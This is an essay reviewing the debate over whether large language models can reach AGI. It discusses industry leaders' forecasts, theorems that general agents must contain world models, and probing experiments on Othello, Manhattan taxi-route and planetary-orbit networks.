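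Hassabis's remarks about creativity are a greater problem for Amodei. A thousand tireless programmers could quickly find the missing step if it is mostly a matter of trying many variations, but they might only improve existing methods if it requires the kind of new idea Hassabis says AI cannot yet have. Neither man could show in January which kind of step was needed. Amodei said their difference "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding", and acknowledged that Hassabis might be "just right".

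Anthropic earned much of its reputation from models that write code, and the moderator pointed out that it was raising money at an extraordinary valuation. Mowshowitz denied that Amodei talks about short timelines and existential risk to attract investors. He thought such talk put investors off, which was why other labs had played it down. His argument is convincing for extinction risk but less so for timelines, since investors would presumably like to hear that a company's product will soon do the work of software engineers. Mowshowitz believed Amodei was sincere but thought his timeline was unlikely.

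### Altman, Sutskever and the return to research

Sam Altman has been the most optimistic of the leaders in public. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (Wiblin, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*). A month later he wrote that systems which "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. By the time of Davos, which he did not attend, he believed AI was already beginning to slip past AGI towards superintelligence, according to Kahn. These confident statements come with little argument. The last may be true under a loose enough definition of AGI, in which case it doesn't contradict Hassabis. Fortune (2025) noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing, and OpenAI depends on that spending more than Google does.

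Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman, reached a very different conclusion from Altman's. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that an age of scaling, from about 2020 to 2025, was giving way to a new age of research, this time with much bigger computers. He doubted that making models a hundred times larger would transform everything, and thought that they generalised much worse than people. This is close to Hassabis's view, and perhaps slightly more sceptical of scaling. It also suits Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, which is more likely to compete with Google through better ideas than by outspending it.

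Patel thinks the main gap is learning on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argues that even a single job requires judgement and context that change from day to day, so no developer could train all the necessary skills into a model in advance. He says that people who blame companies for adopting AI slowly are making excuses for its missing capabilities. He still expected AGI within a decade or two.

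Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further. He considers LLMs about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, though it is unclear how anyone could measure this. He argues that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation and needs continual correction. If he is right, a world model with fixed weights would go out of date just as an LLM does, and adding one to Gemini would not be enough. He co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning.

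Support for Hassabis also came from inside his company. According to IT之家, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in a paper that LLMs cannot replace human genius because they lack its creative leaps. He proposes that an AI should first build some physical intuition by experimenting in a simulated environment, and only then derive formulas or write code. Under this proposal, better world models would also make AI more creative, which would connect two gaps that Hassabis discussed separately.

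### Marcus, Mitchell and the meaning of "world model"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, welcomed Hassabis's remarks as a sign that Hassabis had come around to his view. In the headline of his post, *Sir Demis Hassabis becomes the latest*, Marcus described Hassabis as calling ChatGPT a "dead-end". Marcus relied on a report in The Times of India, but Hassabis had rejected that description.

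The next day LeCun joined a company that Marcus believed was working on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and logical rules. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus said both events vindicated a plan for hybrid systems that he had published in 2020. He could have made a better case from AlphaGo, the hybrid that Hassabis had used as an example. But even if language models need extra parts, those parts don't have to be symbols and rules, and a video-trained world model like the ones Google was building need not contain any. A reader commented under the second post that people abandoning LLMs is better evidence of the failings of LLMs than of the merits of world models. Marcus has founded two AI companies, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*,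 and his reputation is also at stake after so many years of criticism.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks "world model" has come to stand for everything that current AI lacks, according to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese adaptation of an English article. She expects world models to bring real improvements but worries that the industry will use the label to cover every gap between today's systems and AGI. Researchers do not yet know exactly what a world model should represent, or whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence they want.

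Mitchell's complaint applies to Marcus's headline and to much of the press coverage. It applies less to Hassabis, who also listed continual learning, memory and planning, although he said that planning depends on world models. She also named a gap he had not mentioned, metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of what it does and does not know. This could be as important as anything on his list. If the agent that prepared a tax return in 100 steps could mark the ten it was unsure of, and those ten included all five of its mistakes, the accountant would have to check only those ten.

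MIT News quotes Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as calling it a misconception that "there is a single world model in the brain". He thinks that people switch between many models depending on the task, that human reasoning includes models of other people's minds, and that simply making world models larger is unlikely to reproduce all this. If so, language models may lack many things rather than one, and Hassabis's "one or two" breakthroughs would be too few.

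### How much expert opinion is worth

Nearly all of these people recommend the kind of work their own company does. This does not make them wrong, since people tend to found or join companies that do what they believe in. But their agreement with their own business plans adds little evidence for their views, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

Their forecasts also change quickly. Wiblin describes how expected dates for AGI moved closer in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and then moved back in the second half of the year to later than where they had started. Hassabis's own estimate went from probably three to five years in early 2025, by Wiblin's account, to five to ten years in Davos. The latest models and the general mood probably strongly influence forecasts that change this much within a year.

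Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, argued in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that people should give the forecasts of Hassabis and Amodei at least a 20% chance of being right. He pointed out that anyone who disagrees must be more than 80% sure that two leading scientists are badly mistaken or running some strange marketing campaign. This is a sensible argument for preparing, because even a 20% chance of AGI within a few years would matter a great deal. It has little bearing on whether LLMs would be enough to reach AGI, since Hassabis and Amodei could both be right about the date and still disagree about that.

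The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the best-known survey of researchers on this question in March 2025, ten months before Davos. Of 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of the field, and most had no access to the unreleased models that people like Amodei see. The wording is also vague, because some would have counted reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks as a current approach and others as something new. Hassabis, who thought scaling would "probably" not be enough, might well have answered "unlikely", and so would a researcher who put the chance at 5%. The 76% therefore includes both people who largely agree with Amodei about LLMs and people who agree with LeCun.

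## Theoretical arguments about whether general agents need world models

Hassabis thinks a system needs a world model to plan well, and by LeCun's definition a system without one is not intelligent. Since 1970, several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that capable agents must have such models. Even a valid proof would not settle the argument about LLMs, because a network might acquire a world model just by learning to predict text.

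### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt came from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat in a draughty room. Conant and Ashby measured its success by the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and rises as outcomes become less predictable. The best regulator is the one that minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, so a thermostat that holds a room at exactly 50 °C counts as perfect even though the room is too hot.

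The proof considers a regulator that, in some state of the system, sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. This regulator could lower the entropy by always producing whichever outcome is more common overall, so it is not the best one. The best regulator's actions in any given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy. It then follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby regarded this rule as a model of the system, and concluded that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

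But such a rule need not be much of a model. A doorstop holds a door in place by doing the same thing whichever way the wind blows, so it satisfies the theorem but can't be used to forecast the wind. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Wentworth also pointed out that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to work out. Conant and Ashby admitted that some equally successful regulators are not models, but considered them "unnecessarily complex".

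In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a more general version of the good regulator theorem: an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But those beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the system. The theorem therefore holds more generally, but we can learn very little from it about particular systems, such as doorstops or neural networks.

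Wentworth's own repair is more useful here. Suppose a doctor has to write the shortest possible note about a patient that includes everything a colleague might need tomorrow, without knowing which decision the colleague will face. Wentworth proved that if the possible decisions are varied enough, the shortest adequate note is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system. An agent therefore needs a model to handle a wide enough range of tasks, even though it may not need one for a single task.

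### General agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Hassabis's company, turns this idea into a much stronger result. It proves that a world model can be recovered from the behaviour of any sufficiently general agent, whatever its design or training.

They assume a world with a finite number of states, where the agent always sees which state it is in. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and these probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. Given the same history and goal, it always takes the same action.

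A goal is a series of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest series.

For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success only has to be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

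Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. According to the theorem, the agent's behaviour determines an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The possible error in the agent's world model shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals. Even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals.

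### How the proof works

The earlier wine glass example doesn't work here because the theorem requires that the agent can return to earlier states from any state, and a broken glass can't be restored. Suppose instead that a robot pushes a plastic cup near the edge of a table. Sometimes the cup falls and sometimes it stays, but the robot can always put it back.

A researcher who wants to know what probability of falling is implicit in the robot's behaviour can set it a goal with two options:

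- Press the red button, then push the cup 100 times, with at most r falls.
- Press the blue button, then push the cup 100 times, with more than r falls.

The robot has to press a button before its first push, so it cannot experiment first.

Suppose the true probability of a fall is 0.3. If r is 20, the chance of at most 20 falls is about 2%, so a competent robot presses blue. If r is 40, the chance of at most 40 falls is about 99%, so it presses red. The researcher tries every r in between. The red option's chance of success is 46% at r = 29 and 55% at r = 30, so the best possible robot switches from blue to red at 30. Dividing 30 by the 100 tries gives 0.3. (Richens and colleagues' algorithm first subtracts a half from the switching point, which gives 0.295.) Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces a complete model of the robot's world.

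A less competent robot might switch somewhat too early or too late, because near r = 30 both buttons are almost equally good. The theorem limits how far off the switch can be. Each try consists of two subgoals, and the button adds one more, so 100 tries make a goal of depth 201. The formula then allows an error of up to 0.046 for a perfect robot and 0.065 for one guaranteed to do only half as well as the best.

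This is like offering someone bets on a horse at different odds. Their answers reveal the probability they give it of winning, but not how they arrived at that probability. Richens and colleagues likewise say their theorem proves only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains the information. The agent may not use it for planning.

They tested the method on simulated agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents' training experience grew from 500 to 10,000 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 for goals up to depth 50. The error fell even though the agents failed some goals completely, which the theorem assumes they won't do. But these agents already had an explicit world model, which the method did not inspect. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's behavior,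 but not whether an agent built without one would develop it.

### Agents that only care about the next moment

The theorem does not cover single-step goals. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent needs no world model if its goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action.

Suppose the robot wants the cup to fall on this push, and can push hard or gently. It only has to know that a hard push is more likely to work. It would push hard whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.31 and 0.3, so nobody can recover them from its behaviour. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have identical effects, so any choice is the best one whatever the probabilities are.

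The result is about agents that pick an action, whereas a language model in pre-training has to give probabilities. If the model gives 0.9 where 0.31 would be right, its average loss is higher. The result therefore doesn't exempt LLMs just because they produce one token at a time.

### How far the theorem reaches

Real agents do not see the whole state of the world, and many choose at random between good actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided that δ is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that only has to do half as well as the best could choose the button by tossing a coin, and its choice would reveal nothing.

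The extension applies even to an agent that sees nothing at all, a strange consequence that Cifuentes discusses. The agent can only push at random, but it still has to know the odds to press the right button. The result holds because the goals refer to the true state of the world. If they refer only to what the agent observes, it may be able to perform perfectly without knowing the world behind its observations. Similarly, a coding agent whose goal is to make the tests pass may need an accurate model of the tests but only a poor one of what the program's users want.

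Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakened another assumption by requiring the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals, rather than on every one. If the agent cannot see the whole state, it must also have a memory that distinguishes histories with clearly different futures. But Nayebi adds that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. An agent could therefore have an excellent model of software and almost none of kitchens, which resembles the jagged intelligence that Hassabis complained about.

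The formula also allows a household robot's model to miss rare accidents, which may be the ones that matter most. If one push in 1,000 cracks the table, P is 0.001, and for 100 tries by a perfect robot the formula allows an error of about 0.003. That is three times the probability, so the robot could assume that a push never cracks the table and still meet the standard.

The assumption that the agent can always get back to where it was is also doubtful. People can't unbreak a glass or unsend an email, and planning in the real world is difficult largely because some mistakes are permanent. Irreversible worlds seem unlikely to require less knowledge, but the current proof does not cover them.

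One conclusion from Richens and colleagues supports a different part of Hassabis's argument. Where the world is too complex or changeable to model well in advance, they think an agent will have to keep learning as it acts. On this view, a general agent with fixed weights would at least need to learn a good deal within its context window. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines agents that must infer which environment they are in from their own history alone, and locates the necessary world model in their memory.

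### Whether predicting text produces a world model

In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever disputed that a system trained to predict people's words could never surpass those people. He argued that predicting a token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He still thought that AGI would probably not be exactly this kind of system.

The loss formula shows why this is plausible. Suppose a character in a story moves a cup between a table, a shelf and the floor, and ten sentences later the next word is the cup's location. A network that has lost track of the cup and gives each place a probability of one third has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, compared with 0.05 for one that has kept track and gives the right place 0.95. Training reduces loss, so it favours keeping track of the cup.

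*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) made this idea precise for text produced by a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and emits a token each time. The paper's simplest model emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle. A reader who starts at an unknown point must infer the model's position in the cycle. The reader's belief state is the probability of each position, given the tokens so far.

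At the start, all three positions have a probability of 1/3. If the reader then sees a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so there is a 2/3 probability that the random bit comes next and a 1/3 probability that the fixed 0 does. If another 1 follows, it must have been the random bit, and the reader can be sure that the next token is 0. In general, the new belief η′ after token x is

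η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where η is the old belief as a row of probabilities, T(x) is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next token. At the start, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true after the sequence 1, 0. But if that next token is 0, the one after it is two thirds likely to be 1 in the first case and certain to be 1 in the second.

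Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such machines and looked for belief states inside them. For one machine with three hidden states, the theory predicts that the belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear probe found the same fractal in the network's activity. It emerged gradually during training and vanished when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input. For another machine, many different belief states lead to the same next-token probabilities, but the network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

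More recent work has found similar results in larger models and more natural text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave open LLMs the output of hidden Markov models in their context windows. Linear probes could read the belief states, and interfering with those states changed the LLMs' predictions. The hidden Markov models were fairly predictable, so the result may not hold for more complicated processes. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) put a hidden variable with eight possible values into ordinary-looking text and trained a model on that text. The model tracked the variable, though more noisily than an ideal reader would.

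This is good evidence that next-token prediction can teach a network to track a hidden state, but weaker evidence that ordinary training will produce a complete or compact model. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a training task, in which the network predicts its own next internal state, to encourage belief states directly. This task would be largely unnecessary if ordinary training reliably produced compact belief states.

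### What text leaves out

In these experiments, the hidden state is the state of the machine that wrote the text. For ordinary text, the equivalent is what the writer knows, wants and chooses to mention. A perfect predictor of ordinary text would have to model the world only as far as it affects what people write.

No amount of training on text can show which of two possible worlds is real if people would have written the same texts in both. Text can still teach a network a lot about the physical world. A network can learn from physics textbooks how to calculate that a cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table. But few people have ever described how much a particular cotton shirt slips between two fingers.

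The incentive can also be very weak. Suppose a detail about slipping shirts would reduce the loss by 1, but only on one token in a million. Learning it would lower the average loss by only 0.000001. A network of limited size may reduce its loss more by learning something else, even though a robot might need such rare knowledge in an unusual situation.

There is a more fundamental problem with causes. Imagine a long record of a room in which a switch is up whenever a lamp is on, and down whenever it is off. Perhaps the switch controls the lamp, or perhaps the lamp has a timer and a motor that moves the switch. Both explanations give the same value for

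p(lamp on | switch up)

but they can give different values for

p(lamp on | do(switch up))

where "do" means that someone moves the switch by hand. A predictor can learn the first probability from the record alone. To learn the second, it needs either an experiment or some other assumption about how the room works.

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan perfectly in a world where two variables change together without knowing which one influences the other. By contrast, an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, explained in *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, shows that an agent must have learned the causes that affect its success if it still performs well after a wide enough range of changes to its world. Adapting to changes in the world therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same world. Nayebi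 shows that even knowing the exact probabilities of every action's results is not generally enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a cup that fell after a hard push would have stayed put after a gentle one.

LLMs can partly overcome these limits because text contains the results of other people's experiments and often states causes outright. An electrician's manual, for example, explains what the switch does. Reinforcement learning also lets a model try actions and learn from the results, at least in software. The limits apply at least as much to video, so training on recordings does not by itself remove them.

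### Whether errors must compound

LeCun has another theoretical objection, which is about how LLMs write and not about what they learn. In 2023, according to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), he argued that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is entirely correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.00004, so one answer in 23,000 would be free of errors. Even with one error per 1,000 tokens, only 37% of such answers would be. If this argument were right, LLMs could not do long tasks however much they knew.

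The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent. If 90% of answers contain no errors, and in the other 10% the model misunderstands the question and gets one token in ten wrong, the average error rate is still 0.01, but the chance of a perfect answer is 90%. Data on real models do not fit the formula well either. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 59% on three-digit problems to 4% on four-digit ones, and no single error rate per step can produce both figures. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) re-examines this experiment and argues that accuracy depends less on length than on how many pieces of information the model has to combine.

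Dependence between errors can also make things worse. A model reads its own output, so an early mistake may lead to others. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that a model which has written some wrong digits may go on producing wrong ones, because that is how the text seems to continue. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for this, in which the error rate at step t is

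q(1 + c)^(t − 1)

where q is the rate without earlier mistakes and c is the influence of each one. With q = 0.001 and c = 0.005, for instance, the rate would reach about 15% by step 1,000. The paper does not estimate q or c for any real model, so this shows only that errors could snowball.

LeCun's formula also assumes that a model cannot undo an early mistake, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) repeats this claim. A plain LLM cannot delete a token it has written, but it can write "that is wrong" and redo the step. A coding agent can also delete the file that contains the mistake.

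Checking greatly raises the chance of success. If the 1,000 tokens are divided into ten stages of 100 and e stays at 0.01, each stage has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of being correct. If a test catches every faulty stage and the model may try each stage up to ten times, the chance that all ten attempts at a stage fail is 0.63¹⁰, about 1%, so the whole answer succeeds about 90% of the time. This uses a little under three times as many tokens.

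This example is optimistic, because real tests miss some errors, and a model that lacks a piece of knowledge may make the same mistake ten times. Compounding errors are a serious problem where nobody can check or undo the intermediate steps, but a much smaller one in programming. This agrees with Hassabis's explanation of why AI does best where a program can verify the answer.

World models have the same problem when they predict many steps ahead. Robots deal with this by observing the world again every few steps and replanning. An LLM agent does much the same when it reads the output of its tests.

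### What the theorem implies for language models

Richens and colleagues think their theorem removes a main reason for trying to build general agents without world models, since a general agent will have to learn one anyway. They also see it as a reason to build the model explicitly, as LeCun recommends.

But the theorem applies to any agent that turns a history and a goal into an action, which is what an LLM does when it runs a computer or a robot. An LLM agent capable enough to meet the theorem's conditions would already contain a world model, in the sense that someone could recover one from its choices. If LLMs cannot learn such a model, they will not become that capable. The theorem is compatible with both possibilities, so it supports Hassabis's view that general agents need world models, but not the view that LLMs lack them or that developers must build a separate one.

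The theorem also uses "world model" in a broader sense than Hassabis did. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that any rule for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. Hassabis wanted a robot to imagine many trajectories and compare them, but an agent could satisfy the theorem without doing this.

There may still be good practical reasons to build a separate world model. Richens and colleagues mention that an explicit one can help an agent learn from less data and makes it easier for people to check the agent's plans for safety. These are reasons to expect a separate model to be a better way to build a general agent, but only experiments can show how much better. Experiments are also needed to find out whether networks trained on sequences acquire a usable model at all, and researchers have studied this with board games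 and taxi routes.

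## Experiments on small networks trained in known worlds

Researchers can train a small network on sequences from a world whose complete state is easy to write down, such as lists of moves in a board game or on a street map, and compare what the network has learned with the true state at every step. It is hard to check an LLM this way because nobody can write down the complete state of the world that a web page describes. Researchers also choose all of the small network's training data, so they can be sure that it has never been trained on a description of the board or the map.

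### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change several squares, so a list of moves does not directly show what is on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Its input was only the names of squares, with no rules and no hint that C4 is next to B4. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 110,000 championship games. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation,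 Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

To check whether the network represented the board, they trained probes to read from its activity whether each square was black, white or empty. On new positions, the best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. A powerful probe might reconstruct the board from the moves by itself, so they also tried it on a network with random weights, where it got about 26% wrong. The much lower error on the trained network must therefore come from what that network learned in training.

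A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed the activity in the middle of a calculation until the probe read E6 as, for example, black instead of white, and then let the network finish. Different moves are legal on the altered board. Judged by that board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, which is hard to explain by memorised games.

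Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) showed in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* why such interventions are necessary. The board could be decoded with probes from a single-layer network even though that network did not use it to choose moves, while a four-layer network did use it.

Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complicated probe, because simple linear ones got at least 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for these categories was 99.6% accurate, and they could change how the network represented a square by adding a vector to its activity. So a probe may fail to find a world model only because it looks for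 different categories from the ones the network uses.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in the game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so its representation of the board does not fully explain how it predicts moves. It may use shortcuts at that stage, since most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves.

The basic result has been found in more than one model design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

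### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. They imagined a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

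The researchers trained networks on directions for taxi rides through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns. The starts and destinations came from real taxi data, but the researchers generated the routes. One network trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

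Their tests use the fact that a taxi's possible routes depend only on its current location and destination, not on the route it has already taken.

The compression test checks whether a network treats identical situations alike. Suppose one taxi drives north and then east, another drives east and then north, and both reach the same corner on the way to the same hotel. From there, any route that is legal for the first taxi is also legal for the second. The researchers drew 30 continuations from the network after the first route and checked whether it gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second route too. The pair of routes failed the test if any continuation did not meet this threshold.

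The distinction test checks whether a network distinguishes between different situations. When two taxis are at different corners, some continuations are legal for only one of them. Recall is the share of these real differences that appear in the network's predictions, and precision is the share of differences in its predictions that are real.

| Training routes | Top prediction legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
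|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compression test is very strict. If each continuation had a 2.3% chance of failing, independently of the others, half of all pairs would fail. The random-walk network's score of 0.50 could therefore mean that it was right about nearly 98% of continuations.

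Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes. They used real streets wherever a route was possible and added a false street only where it was not. Even for the random-walk network, the map contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. When they reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, it looked much better, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

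The shortest-path network found the true shortest path 97% of the time, but it handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half its turns.

Othello-GPT showed the same pattern. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and almost always finished games legally despite random changes to its moves. The championship version scored 0.00, and when 10% of its moves were changed, only 5% of its games were legal throughout. The compression score may be a little unfair to this version, because the order of moves could reveal how strong the players are and so help to predict their next moves, but this concern does not apply to the legality result.

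### What is inside the taxi network

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-walk network and found a much better map than its routes suggested. They could read the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the internal pattern for its real location and adding the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then usually chose the correct turn for the new intersection. The map was less complete for streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection and a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of streets.

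They think the network makes illegal turns because it loses track of the taxi's location. The network has to store thousands of intersections in a limited space, so their patterns overlap. When the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination, which was very rare in training, the pattern for its true location becomes weak, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network then picks a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the true one, and the turn appears in the reconstruction as an impossible street. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups don't cause illegal turns.

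The network can also get a low compression score even when it locates the taxis correctly. Beckmann and colleagues found that it had located both taxis correctly in all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed the test. The errors came later, during difficult continuations. When the researchers kept strengthening the pattern for the correct location, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well below 1, so either the repair was incomplete or the network has other faults.

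The shortest-path network really did have a poor map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of its intersections and 24% of its streets. (Vafa and colleagues' probe had found the right intersection in 91% of test positions for this kind of network, so the two methods disagree about how much it knows.)

The training data seem to matter most. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found the same difference in small grid worlds. A network trained on random exploration developed a map-like representation, while one trained on optimal routes relied on rules tied to particular paths. Further training on random walks helped the second network generalise better, but it kept its old strategy.

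Changing the training task helps too, though less. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* added the task of predicting the network's next internal state, which raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under heavy detours from 85% to 95%. Without that task, the network's compression score of 0.65 was still better than the 0.50 in the original study, probably in part because it went through the data six times instead of once. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once improves both compression and robustness to detours. The next-latent experiments confirmed only the improvement with detours.

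### Planetary orbits

A map lists facts about one place, whereas a physical law applies everywhere. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits arrives at Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum.

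They then trained the network a little more to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. If it already used something like Newton's law, this should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. They also gave it more training data from other solar systems and used an algorithm to search for the formula that best described its answers. The algorithm found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the answers of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

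One objection is that the force depends on the planet's mass, which the network could not have learned from the orbits. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two true values of the force from each test system. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and still got the wrong law.

They applied a more general version of this test, called an inductive bias probe, to Othello. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that relies on board positions should give the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62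 on the second, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84.

The same paper also has evidence that training on Othello taught the network something useful about the board. When the new task was to say which colour had more discs, the trained transformer reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%. The networks were especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves, but not the whole board.

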